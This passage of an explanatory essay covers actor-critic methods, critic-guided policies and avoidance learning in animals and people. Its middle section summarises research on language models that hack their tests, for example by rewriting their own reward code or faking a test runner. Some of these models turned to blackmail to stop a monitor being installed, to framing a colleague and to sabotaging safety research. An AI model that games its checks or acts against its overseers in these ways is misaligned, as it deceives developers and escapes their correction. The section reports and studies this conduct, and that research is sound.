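$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D\,\cup\,p^\pi}\left[Q(s,\mu(s))-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{\mathrm{off}}\,\|\,\pi)\right]$$

Here p^π stands for the situations the policy reaches, and π^off is the policy after offline training. The second term penalises moving away from π^off.

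Both methods improved on the unmodified policy in many of the eight tasks, often by wide margins (the paper shows the gains only in a chart). They also often beat best-of-N sampling. The critic never changed, so the gains came from information already in it. But the unmodified policy had been extracted by weighted imitation, which made the worst use of the critic in the paper's comparison. The gains would probably have been smaller with a policy extracted by the critic-gradient method.

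These results need not conflict with the Procgen findings, in which critics memorised their training levels and gave poor estimates elsewhere. A Q critic only has to compare actions in the same situation. If it scores every speed 5 too high in an unfamiliar place, the gradient is unchanged and OPEX still moves the action in the right direction. The critic in the Ninja example compared two screens with different backgrounds, so its errors didn't cancel.

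### Steering a policy that has only imitated

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and don't train the actor on the critic's scores at all. They train one network to imitate a dataset and another to estimate Q, then combine them only when the robot acts. The combined policy they aim for is

$$\pi(a|s)\;\propto\;\hat\pi(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

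where π̂ is the imitating policy and β sets how strongly it holds the result back. For the robot with the shortcut, a β of 1 raises the chance of taking the shortcut from 0.09% to 92%. A β of 10 raises it only to 0.24%.

Zhou and colleagues' imitating policy is a flow model, which starts from random numbers and refines them into an action over several small steps. The critic has learned only from finished actions, so its scores for half-finished ones are unreliable. Their method, Q-guided flow (QGF), therefore makes a quick guess at the finished action and uses the critic's gradient there:

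$$\hat a = a_t+(1-t)\,v(s,a_t,t)\qquad a_{t+\delta}=a_t+\delta\left(v(s,a_t,t)+\tfrac{1}{\beta}\nabla_{\hat a}Q(s,\hat a)\right)$$

The time *t* runs from 0 to 1, δ is the step length, and *v* is the direction in which the imitating network would move the action.

On 20 simulated manipulation tasks, with the same critic for every method, QGF did slightly better than the best method that trained its actor on the critic. It clearly beat a method that, much like OPEX, adjusts only the finished action. Zhou and colleagues suggest that guidance during the refinement helps the policy choose between different kinds of action. If the dataset shows a robot grasping a cup from the left or the right, adjusting a finished grasp from the left won't turn it into one from the right, but adjusting it early in the refinement might.

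One of Zhou and colleagues' comparisons is close to an ideal test of whether an actor has absorbed its critic's information. They took the critic from QAM, a strong actor-critic method that trains its critic on actions from its own actor, and used it to guide a policy that had only imitated the dataset. The guided imitator outperformed QAM's own actor on average over the 20 tasks, with four runs each, so the critic's scores supported better behaviour than the actor trained on them had reached. The result doesn't show which actions the actor and critic disagreed about, because they report only performance, not how each ranked the actions.

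There are now many methods for steering a frozen policy. *QPILOTS* (2026) proposes a new one and compares it with several others, including one that takes the best of 32 samples and one that learns small corrections to finished actions.

In *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?*, Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) studied robots that collect a batch of attempts with a fixed policy, retrain on everything collected so far, and repeat. On six simulated tasks, they compared weighted imitation with drawing several actions and taking the one the critic scored highest. Weighted imitation started out stronger on nearly every task but didn't improve on any of them with retraining, while choosing by score improved a great deal. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that weighted imitation uses the critic badly, though Dong and colleagues did not test the critic-gradient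 method.

They then had a real robot arm hang a roll of tape on a hook, starting from five demonstrations. Three rounds of 30 attempts, with the actor and critic both retrained after each round, improved the success rate by 30%. They also trained a critic on 90 attempts and used it to choose among actions from a policy trained only on the five demonstrations. This did worst of all the methods they tried. A critic can only choose among the actions the policy proposes, and a policy trained on five demonstrations proposes few different ones. The result is only suggestive, because it comes from one task on one robot. The study is also much smaller than Zhou and colleagues', whose main datasets held 100 million steps.

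### Language models and their leftover critics

PPO trains a language model together with a value model, which estimates the reward a partly written text will earn once the language model finishes it. Developers usually discard the value model after training. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, used it to guide the writing. Before the language model wrote each token (a word or piece of a word), they ran 50 simulations of an AlphaZero-style search, in which the language model proposes continuations and the value model scores them.

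One task was to continue a negative opening so that the text turned positive, or the reverse. The table gives the share of texts that ended with the desired sentiment.

| Method | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 52.4% | 65.3% |
| Best of 50 texts, chosen by the value model | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Search with the value model | 86.7% | 91.1% |

The 52% in the middle row is surprisingly low. If the language model succeeds about half the time on a given opening, 50 attempts will almost certainly include a success, so a value model that could identify one should have scored much higher. Perhaps the value model couldn't compare finished texts because it had learned to score unfinished ones. The search also used the actual reward whenever a simulated continuation reached the end of a text, so some of its gain may have come from the reward rather than the value model.

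Search helped less on other tasks. It cut the worst toxicity in sampled texts by 34%, but it raised the average reward of a chatbot trained to be helpful and harmless only from 1.72 to 1.75. When Liu, Cohen and colleagues replaced the value model with the reward model, which scores complete texts, the chatbot's reward was 1.70, slightly below that of the language model alone.

They also tried using the value model without the search, choosing each token by value alone from the language model's ten most likely options. The chatbot's reward fell to 0.89, about half of what the language model achieved by itself. The actor's probabilities therefore held a great deal of information that the critic's scores did not, presumably including which words read naturally together. In the sentiment task, human judges more often found the language model's unaided texts on topic than those written with the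 full search, by 44% to 37% when the target was positive and by 50% to 30% when it was negative. By a simple estimate, running 50 simulations per token also makes writing 100 times slower, although reusing parts of the search reduces this.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) later tested value models on mathematical reasoning in *VinePPO* and found them barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps in a solution. They replaced the learned critic with repeated sampling. Because text generation can restart from any point, they had the language model finish the solution several times from the same step and used the average result as the step's value. If four of eight attempts succeed from one step and one of eight from another, the estimates are 0.5 and 0.125. These estimates are noisy and need extra computation, but they are unbiased and don't depend on a network generalising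 well.

If a critic ranks steps almost at random and its guidance fails to help, the experiment doesn't show whether the actor has absorbed its feedback. Many newer methods for tuning language models, such as direct preference optimisation, train no value model, so there is no critic to consult and any disagreement has to be with a grader. The strongest recent results on consulting a critic come from simulated robots, where the critics are accurate enough to be worth following.

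### When the highest score is a mistake

The action with the highest score also tends to be the one with the largest error in its favour. Suppose 16 actions are all worth 0 and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will average about 1.8. With 100 such actions, it will average about 2.5.

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) showed that this also happens when an actor trains on a critic's scores. The actor drifts towards actions that the critic overrates, and because the critic's targets include its own scores for the actor's next action, the overestimate spreads to earlier situations. The paper's remedy is to train two critics and use the lower of their scores in the targets. The scores may then be too low, but this does less damage because training steers the actor away from underrated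 actions.

When the critic's errors are random and equally large for all actions, choosing by score is less useful but not harmful on average. It becomes harmful when the errors are larger for unfamiliar actions. Suppose the robot has one familiar route worth 1, which the critic scores correctly, and ten untried routes worth −2 each, which it scores with errors that have a standard deviation of 3. In 82% of cases, at least one untried route scores above 1, so a robot that follows the highest score takes an untried route and loses 2. An actor that copies past trips takes the familiar route and gets 1. If the critic is still learning, a few bad trips will correct the score, but if it is frozen, the robot will repeat the mistake every time it returns.

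Zhou and colleagues found the same problem. One of the methods they tested took the critic's gradient at half-finished actions, which the critic had never learned to score. It reached higher critic scores than any other gradient method, including their own, but performed badly because it produced unfamiliar actions that the critic overrated. A rise in the critic's score is therefore not evidence that consulting the critic helped, which only the reward can show.

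This is why the policy-extraction methods all keep the policy close to the recorded actions in some way. Unlike the critic's scores, the actor indicates which actions are familiar. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical version of this point for critics that are linear in their inputs. Its upper bound on the critic's error is larger when the data poorly cover the situations and actions that the policy leads to. Consulting the critic changes the policy, which can move the robot away from the data on which the critic was accurate.

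The actor's choice is therefore safer when the critic favours an action unlike anything in its data, when nothing will correct the critic afterwards, or when the reward leaves out something the actor learned by imitation, such as fluent writing. It is also safer when the critic's top scores are nearly equal, since a single training update can reverse their order. Some designs build in a margin for this reason. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts training with an existing controller in charge of most actions. The new policy takes over for a step if the critic scores its action above the best score so far in the episode by a set margin. Otherwise, it takes over with a probability that rises to 1 by the end of training.

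## Do language models act against the graders that trained them?

Several current reinforcement learning methods for language models use no critic, so any conflict has to be with the grader that scores the answers. To show such a conflict, an experimenter has to find a new behaviour in the trained model and check that the same grader would give it a low score. Experimenters have found many new behaviours, some of them alarming, but have rarely run the grader on them.

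### From a score to a change in the model

Tests are the simplest graders. The model writes a program, the test suite runs it, and the score is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. People can also grade answers, but they are slow, so developers usually collect a limited number of human choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to them. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and predicts how often people will prefer answer A to answer B:

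$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The reward model can then grade answers that no person has read.

Whatever the grader, its score changes the model through an update like the actor's in the first section:

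$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{answer}\,|\,\text{prompt})$$

The baseline *b* is the value the score has to exceed. In PPO, the critic supplies it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no critic because the model answers the same prompt several times and the group's average score is the baseline. If two of eight programs pass their tests, the average is 0.25, so each passing program is 0.75 above it and each failing one 0.25 below. If all eight pass, every difference is 0 and the model learns nothing more from that prompt.

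Much of the account of actors and critics carries over to a model trained this way. The effects of past scores still accumulate in the model, rare answers still get little feedback, and an update on one prompt still changes the model's answers to others. The parts that depend on a critic's forecasts, such as the memorised level lengths in Procgen, don't carry over. A grader judges a finished answer and doesn't forecast, and its scores don't shift as the policy changes. It also remains available after training, which should make conflicts easier to check than in CoinRun. But many graders are narrow, so a test suite for a sorting program, for example, can't meaningfully score an email.

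### Cheating on tests, and what comes with it

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task, for instance by making a program exit before its tests run. A model that does this is still acting in line with its grader's judgement, because the grader gives the hack full marks. Researchers worry about what else changes when a model learns to hack. In an early example, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks, starting with flattery. The models then occasionally rewrote the code that computed their own reward.

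In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much broader effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model knowledge of certain hacks, either through hints in its prompt or through synthetic documents added to its training text. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, rewarding programs that passed their tests. The model learned to hack and also became misaligned on all six evaluations of other behaviour, where it pretended to share its developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious actors. This result shows that hacking spread into other misbehaviour, but not that the model acted against the grader that trained it, because coding tests can't score a conversation with a malicious user.

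*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an open version of the experiment with more detail about the scores. Jose and Stastny used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. Correct programs fail these tests, so the model could pass them only by hacking. The prompt included hints about the hacks, and the runs that learned the hacks ended up using them nearly 100% of the time.

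They then measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from an automated auditor that put the model through 101 scenarios, and two came from staged office situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitor that detects misaligned AI. In the other, it could frame a colleague for a compliance violation so that the firm would expand the AI's role. The runs that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36, well above control runs with the loopholes closed.

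Claude Sonnet 4.6, a separate language model that played no part in the training, judged these transcripts. The test suite that trained the model could not have scored a blackmail email. The model's behavior may conflict with an older grader, because Meta had already tuned the model to be a helpful assistant, and whatever scored its answers then would presumably have marked blackmail down. If so, the later training overrode the earlier, much as a second goal did for some of the maze agents in Brown and Young's study. Jose and Stastny didn't score the transcripts with any grader from that earlier stage.

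Other studies measure the spread differently but leave the same gap. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model only to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracks a measure of how far a model has internalised the grader's score as opposed to the task. Across saved copies of the model, this measure accounted for 77% of the variation in misaligned answers to general questions. It began to rise about 40 training steps before the hacking and about 45 before the misaligned answers. This is some evidence that the internal change comes first, but it doesn't prove that the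 change causes the hacking or the misaligned answers. The general questions included no coding tasks and no information about the evaluator, so the study doesn't show whether the evaluator would have rated the answers highly.

Models can learn to game a criterion without being trained on scores. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to imitate conversations in which an assistant games a criterion that the user has announced. In one, the user asks for a glossary of financial terms and says they will judge it by the number of entries, and the assistant pads it by defining the same things twice under different names. The tuned models went on to game unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic ones, and some became misaligned in other ways. The new hacks don't conflict with the announced criterion, which would reward them, and the criterion has no bearing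 on the other misaligned behavior.

### When hacking doesn't spread

The broader misalignment doesn't always appear. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks with many loopholes. They used no synthetic documents, and the models found the hacks on their own. Both learned to hack often, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking. However, their misalignment rates were about zero on all of Anthropic's six tests except the monitor test, which Kimi sometimes failed before the training too.

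The two models can become broadly misaligned, since both did when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on examples in the older way. Their best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general character. They also suspect that synthetic documents may prepare a model to treat "reward hacking" as a single trait, perhaps one it associates with a malicious persona. They admit that their training may have been too weak. The choice of model also matters, since Jose and Stastny got clear misalignment from Llama through hints in the prompt, without any documents.

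Yudelson and Ivanov's models departed less dramatically from what their graders would have rewarded. In one new task, the models could find a file containing the reward function. They exploited it successfully the few times they looked at it, but usually they didn't look. In a number-guessing task, both models took the highest-reward action when they found it, but they rarely explored enough to find it. As with the robot and its untried shortcut, the grader would have scored the action highly, but the policy rarely reached it. Yudelson and Ivanov mention a slight penalty for long answers during training as one possible reason.

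### The same score under a different instruction

Anthropic's team found that changing the training prompt could prevent most of the broader misalignment. In this method, called inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable and remove the instruction afterwards. Jose and Stastny tried it with an instruction that hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Their models hacked just as before, and the hacks received the same test scores, but the models' misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

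The update rule explains how this is possible. The score enters it only through *r* − *b*, a single number that sets the size of the update and whether it makes the answer more or less likely. The rest of the update comes from the gradient, which depends on the prompt, the answer and what the network already associates with them. A hack that the prompt permits and a hack that it forbids can both score 1, but the network learns to follow an odd instruction from the first and to cheat from the second.

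Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied the effect in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates given answers and receives no scores. They trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, which leaves little pressure to change the model's general habits. For a choice between two languages, training pushes the model towards Spanish in proportion to 1 − π, where π is the probability that it would already answer in Spanish. If that probability is 1% without the instruction and 95% with it, the instruction reduces 1 − π from 0.99 to 0.05.

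One of their experiments supports this explanation directly. They first taught a model to associate the name Alice with capital letters and the name Bob with Spanish. A training prompt that relied on one of these associations worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned the association. They also found that the prompt has to describe the unwanted trait, since a similar prompt that mentioned writing code but not the flaw had no effect.

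Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on programming answers that all hard-coded the expected result. When the training prompts asked for hard-coding, the model later wrote more correct programs and fewer hacks than one trained on the same answers with ordinary prompts. Two of the four instructions they tested left it better than it had been before training. In four of the five cases they examined, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also protected better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case was the programming model, which before training never hacked in response to any of the instructions. Inoculation still worked, so a fall in surprise can't be the whole explanation.

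Part of the effect may come from changing the prompt between training and use. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), reran seven published set-ups with extra controls. In some of them, an irrelevant line in the training prompt, such as a fact about Venus, also suppressed the learned behaviour once they removed the line, because the model had tied the behaviour to it. When they used thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt, which left the model no fixed text to tie the behaviour to, much of the protection usually disappeared. In their rerun of the reward-hacking conversations, most of the effect on broad misalignment disappeared. They used a single training run for each result and couldn't determine how much of the effect remains after accounting for the prompt change.

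Misbehaviour confined to one prompt may return under a similar one. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that models that seemed clean on standard questions could still turn misaligned when given the inoculation prompt, a harmless prompt in the same form, or even one with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers reduced the problem but did not remove it. Ordinary safety questions can miss such behaviour. In a related test without inoculation, they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of plain questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions when the prompt asked for a reply in the form of code. These are small fine-tuning experiments, but the question is practical because Anthropic has used inoculation in training its production models.

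### Teaching the permission in advance

Jose and Stastny also tested whether a model could learn beforehand that hacking is acceptable, so that the training prompts would not need to change. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then described hacking favourably, held to this view when challenged, and judged its own hacked programs more leniently than before. After training on the hackable tests, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, higher than in any run without the documents.

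The documents also made the model start hacking sooner, but that probably isn't the reason. Once every answer in a GRPO group is a successful hack, every reward equals the group average and the updates stop, so each run gets about the same amount of training in hacking whenever the hacking starts. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between hacking and bad behaviour, which the model had presumably learned from its original training text. The documents worked as intended when there was no existing link to undo. A second set connected hacking with judging actions by their consequences, and after the model learned to hack, it gave significantly more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny's corpus was small compared with a model's original training text, and they tested only one model, so a larger effort might undo the link.

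A model's statements about a behaviour are therefore a poor guide to how reinforcing that behaviour will change the model. The model's statements approved of the hack and the hack passed the tests, but the model still became more misaligned.

### A model that passes up points

One inoculation result comes close to a real conflict with the grader. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a task in which a model has to combine given numbers into a correct arithmetic expression, and can cheat by editing the file that checks it. Two small models cheated nearly 100% of the time with a line added to the training prompt and almost stopped without it, even though editing the checker would still have let them pass.

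An honest correct answer earns the same mark as a hack, so the model conflicts with its grader only on problems where an honest attempt fails. On those problems it gives up a mark that the hack would have earned, and so avoids something its grader scores highly. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes inoculation in similar terms, as cutting the connection between a model's behaviour in use and the flawed part of its training reward. Developers want this conflict, but it would probably not survive further training without the added line, because any hack the model happened to try would score above its group's average.

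### Following a mistaken grader too closely

Most reward hacking is a failure in the opposite direction, in which the model does what the grader scores highest and the grader is wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised answers against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. When they drew many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the large model's score followed the curve

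$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* measures how far the answers have moved from those of the starting model (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and the constants α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 2 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at 4 when *d* is 4 and is back to 0 when *d* is 8. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log *d* in place of the second *d*. Larger reward models trained on more data held up for longer.

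A policy on the falling part of the curve gets higher scores from its grader than ever before. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger found the same mechanism in actors that drift towards actions their critic overrates, but real rewards correct a critic during ordinary training, whereas they don't correct a fixed reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that maximises the proxy reward while degrading or bypassing the intended goal.

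Current models exploit their graders with some ingenuity. Yudelson and Ivanov built an environment with tests so varied that no single trick was supposed to work on all of them. The only thing the tests had in common was that each ended in a command that had to report success, and GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that runs the commands with a dummy that always reports success. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the tests were wrong, so the grader rewarded only failure at the real task. The models still reached a hack rate of nearly 100%, although a model that resisted the grader would have done the real task better.

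### Do ratings express reward, value or advantage?

So far we have treated the grader's score as reward. When the grader is a reward model fitted to people's choices, whether its score is reward depends on what those people had in mind. The can-collecting robot shows how much difference this can make. The table gives the figures for a low battery under the best policy, which is to recharge when the battery is low and search when it is high.

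| Action | Average next reward | Value of the action | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Wait | 1 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| Search | −1.6 | 1.3 | −1.9 |

A person who rates the immediate result would prefer that the robot wait, while a person who thinks ahead would prefer that it recharge, although recharging itself earns no reward. A reward model fitted to the second person's choices will score recharging highest. A designer who treats that score as reward will train the robot to treat recharging as good in itself.

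Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, proved that this can go badly wrong. They considered people who compare single steps from the same starting point and judge each step by the situation it leads to. The standard method then learns the value of each situation, plus a constant, as the reward. For the robot, a full battery has a value of 6.4 and a low one 3.2. If it received those values as reward, it would keep its battery full and never search for cans, because searching risks draining the battery. It would wait in the office for people to bring cans, and its true return would be 2 instead of 6.4.

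Even a slight confusion between a stage's own reward and the value of what follows can mislead an agent. In the main example, an agent must pass through a stage with a reward of −1 to reach a goal with a large reward, then spend a long time in a neutral state before it can try again. If the goal's reward is 20 and a full round takes 102 steps, the proper policy earns 19 points a round, or about 0.19 a step. But if the learned reward gives the first stage +1 because it leads somewhere good, staying there appears to earn 1 a step, while the full round appears to earn only about 0.21. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

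Advantage is safer to mistake for reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that people's choices often express advantage. In their example, the agent loses 1 point at every step, so any two clips of two steps have the same total reward. One clip shows the best possible play, and the other leaves the agent 4 points worse off. Most people would prefer the first clip, but a method that assumes they add up reward predicts no preference.

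Knox and colleagues proved that if the learned advantages are exact, using them as reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The best action in every situation then scores 0 and all others score less, so only the best policy can reach a total of 0, and none can exceed it. Small errors in the learned advantages can change which policy is best. Suppose the reward model gives a robot 0.10 for recharging and 0.08 for waiting when its battery is low, and 0 for searching when its battery is full. Choosing the action with the higher score correctly leads the robot to recharge. But a robot trained to maximise its discounted total would never recharge, because waiting again and again totals 0.16, while recharging each time totals 0.12. Knox and colleagues recommend taking the action with the highest learned advantage, which avoids both the error and the extra training.

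They apply this to chatbots. Developers typically train a reward model on people's choices between replies and then treat each reply as a separate task, which amounts to setting the discount rate to 0 and ignoring the rest of the conversation. If the ratings expressed immediate reward, that would be a poor choice, because a clarifying question may not please anyone until the next reply. If they express advantage, the raters have already taken the rest of the conversation into account, and choosing the highest-rated reply at each turn is the right policy. The reward model then acts as a critic. Developers of agents that work over many turns might want to add up its scores over a long conversation, but this could bring back the robot's mistake of waiting for small rewards that were never there.

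## Do people and animals act against what they now feel or expect?

An experimenter can run a program's critic on any situation, but psychologists have to use outward signs, such as freezing, sweating or a rating of danger, to estimate what a dog or a person expects. They then compare those signs with behaviour. The best-known mismatches come from experiments on avoidance, in which the subject learns to do something that prevents an unpleasant event.

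### Dogs that kept jumping

Solomon, Kamin and Wynne (1953), in *Traumatic Avoidance Learning*, put dogs in a box divided in two by a hurdle. The light went out on the dog's side, and ten seconds later a strong shock came through the floor unless the dog had jumped the hurdle. The dogs soon jumped in time on every trial. The experimenters then switched the shocks off and ran 200 more trials. None of the dogs stopped jumping. They tended to jump faster over these trials, and their visible signs of fear faded.

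Solomon and colleagues then tried stronger methods to stop the jumping. For some dogs, they blocked the hurdle with a glass barrier, so that the dog had to stay and find that no shock came. Only some of these dogs stopped jumping once the barrier was gone. For others, they electrified the far side, so that jumping led to a shock and staying put did not. Most of those dogs kept jumping, and some yelped before they landed, which suggests that they expected the shock.

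Early psychologists treated avoidance as a simple reflex. *Avoidance learning*, a 2015 review of the theories, describes Bekhterev's dogs, which flexed a leg at a signal that had come before a shock. But a reflex account leaves out the fact that the response cancels the shock. From the 1940s, Hobart Mowrer developed two-factor theory, which became the standard account. In this theory, the signal first comes to produce fear because shocks follow it. Then any action that ends the signal brings relief, which reinforces the action.

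The dogs are a problem for two-factor theory, because if relief from fear maintains the jumping, the jumping should weaken as the fear does. Kamin, Brimer and Black (1963), in *Conditioned Suppression as a Monitor of Fear*, trained rats until they had avoided a shock 1, 3, 9 or 27 times in a row. They then played the warning signal while the rats pressed a lever for food, and measured the rats' fear by how much the pressing dropped. The rats with 27 avoidances in a row showed less fear than those with nine, even though they had more practice at avoiding the shock. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, defenders of two-factor theory reply that fear is a central state or expectation, which outward signs may not reflect.

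### How an actor-critic agent would keep jumping

In 2010 the psychologist Tiago Maia showed that an actor-critic model keeps the core of two-factor theory and also predicts that the jumping persists. In his account, the critic's estimate for the warning signal corresponds to fear, and the actor's preference for jumping is the learned response. The critic's error trains both, but they are stored separately, so the fear can fade while the preference for jumping remains.

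Suppose a shock is worth −10, and a jump has no penalty and ends the trial safely. A few early shocks have brought the critic's estimate for the signal to −8, and the dog is equally likely to jump or stay. The table shows a run of successful jumps, with the step sizes used for the can-collecting robot (0.1 for the critic and 0.4 for the actor).

| Jumps so far | Critic's estimate for the signal | Error from the next jump | Chance of jumping |
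|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | +8 | 50% |
| 1 | −7.2 | +7.2 | 96% |
| 10 | −2.8 | +2.8 | 98% |
| 50 | −0.04 | +0.04 | 99% |

Each safe jump turns out better than the critic estimated, so the error is positive and strengthens the actor's preference for jumping. The same error moves the critic's estimate towards zero. After 50 jumps, the fear and the errors have almost gone, and the actor's preference stays at the level it has reached.

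If the experimenter now switches off the shocks, a dog that jumps every time can't tell the difference. But in the model the dog fails to jump about once in 84 trials, and what it learns then depends on how much fear is left. Just after its first jump, when the estimate is −7.2, an unpunished failure to jump would give an error of +7.2 in favour of staying, and the chance of jumping would drop from 96% to about 9%. After 50 jumps, the same event gives an error of +0.04 and changes almost nothing. So an animal that has lost its fear is harder to retrain than one that is still afraid, whereas two-factor theory predicts the opposite.

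If jumping takes no effort and no shock is coming, jumping and staying are both worth zero, so the fearless dog's strong preference for jumping doesn't yet go against its critic. If each jump carries an effort penalty of 0.1, staying becomes the better choice and the actor and critic disagree. With these step sizes, the dog would then need more than 1,000 trials on average to get back to even odds of jumping, and Solomon and colleagues ran 200.

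The dogs that jumped into shocks are a more striking case. In the model, a punished jump gives an error of −10, but this barely lowers the preference for jumping because the dog is already almost certain to jump. The robot kept driving through its flooded corridor for the same reason. After ten punished jumps, the critic's estimate for the signal would be −6.5 and the dog would look frightened, but it would still jump into the shock 97% of the time.

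### Clicking a button after the shocks have stopped

Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, ran a mild version with people, in two experiments of twenty students each. The students looked at a picture of an office in which a desk lamp turned blue or yellow. The experimenters told them beforehand that a shock to the forearm would follow blue but not yellow, and each student chose a shock level that was uncomfortable but not painful. During some phases a red button appeared on the screen, and clicking it cancelled the shock. On each trial, the students rated the lamp as safe, uncertain or dangerous, and electrodes on the hand recorded how much they sweated.

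| Phase | Trials per colour | Button | Shock after blue | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 2 | absent | always | People rated blue as more dangerous than yellow |
| Avoidance | 8 | present | unless clicked | People clicked mostly on blue, and danger ratings fell |
| Extinction | 8 or 12 | absent | never | Ratings jumped back up, then fell gradually |
| Avoidance test | 4 | present | never | Clicking on blue returned, and ratings stayed low |
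| Last test | 4 | absent | never | Danger ratings for blue rose again |

When the button came back, people clicked it again, less often than before but still more often for blue than for yellow. Neither their ratings nor their sweating rose when it returned. This is roughly what Maia's account predicts. The trials without a button retrain the critic but give the actor no chance to choose whether to click, so the preference for clicking remains when the button returns.

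In the second experiment the button stayed on the screen throughout, but the experimenters told people not to click it during extinction, and nobody did. Clicking still returned when the experimenters lifted the instruction, but it had dropped more than in the first experiment. In the model, this is because people who could have clicked but didn't were choosing an alternative to clicking, and the error when no shock followed could strengthen that alternative. Without a button, there was no alternative to strengthen. Vervliet and Indekeu suggest that people may learn more effectively not to avoid when the cue for avoiding is in front of them.

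The researchers acknowledge two weaknesses. First, fear never disappeared completely, even after 12 trials without a shock, so a little remaining fear may have been enough to bring back an action that had no drawbacks. Second, participants gave up nothing by clicking. This is similar to carrying a pill for panic attacks and never taking it, but most avoidance that troubles patients makes them give up a great deal.

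In *Persistent Active Avoidance Correlates with Activity in Prelimbic Cortex and Ventral Striatum* (2015), Bravo-Rivera and colleagues gave hungry rats a choice, when a signal warned of shock, between pressing a lever for food and standing on a platform that protected them but had no food. The experimenters then removed the platform and gave the signal without shocks until the rats no longer froze at it. When they put the platform back, many rats returned to it at the signal, giving up food.

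Longer practice makes avoidance more persistent. *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* compared rats trained for 8 days with rats trained for 20. The two groups avoided about equally well by the end of training. After extinction with the avoidance response blocked, 37% of the 8-day group and 75% of the 20-day group kept avoiding. A preference that builds up with practice would produce this difference, but the 20-day rats were also more anxious and lost their fear much more slowly during extinction. A longer period of extinction undid the harm from the extra training. So at least part of the persistence came from fear that hadn't faded.

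### Perhaps they still expect the shock

The main rival to Maia's account is that avoidance maintains fear because someone who always clicks never finds out that the shock has gone. The person still takes the signal to mean danger and the click to mean safety. If the signal alone counts for −10 and the click for +10, the two cancel and the person expects nothing bad. Nothing bad happens, so there is no prediction error to learn from. Psychologists call this protection from extinction, and Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009) reported it in people in *Safety Behaviours Preserve Threat Beliefs*.

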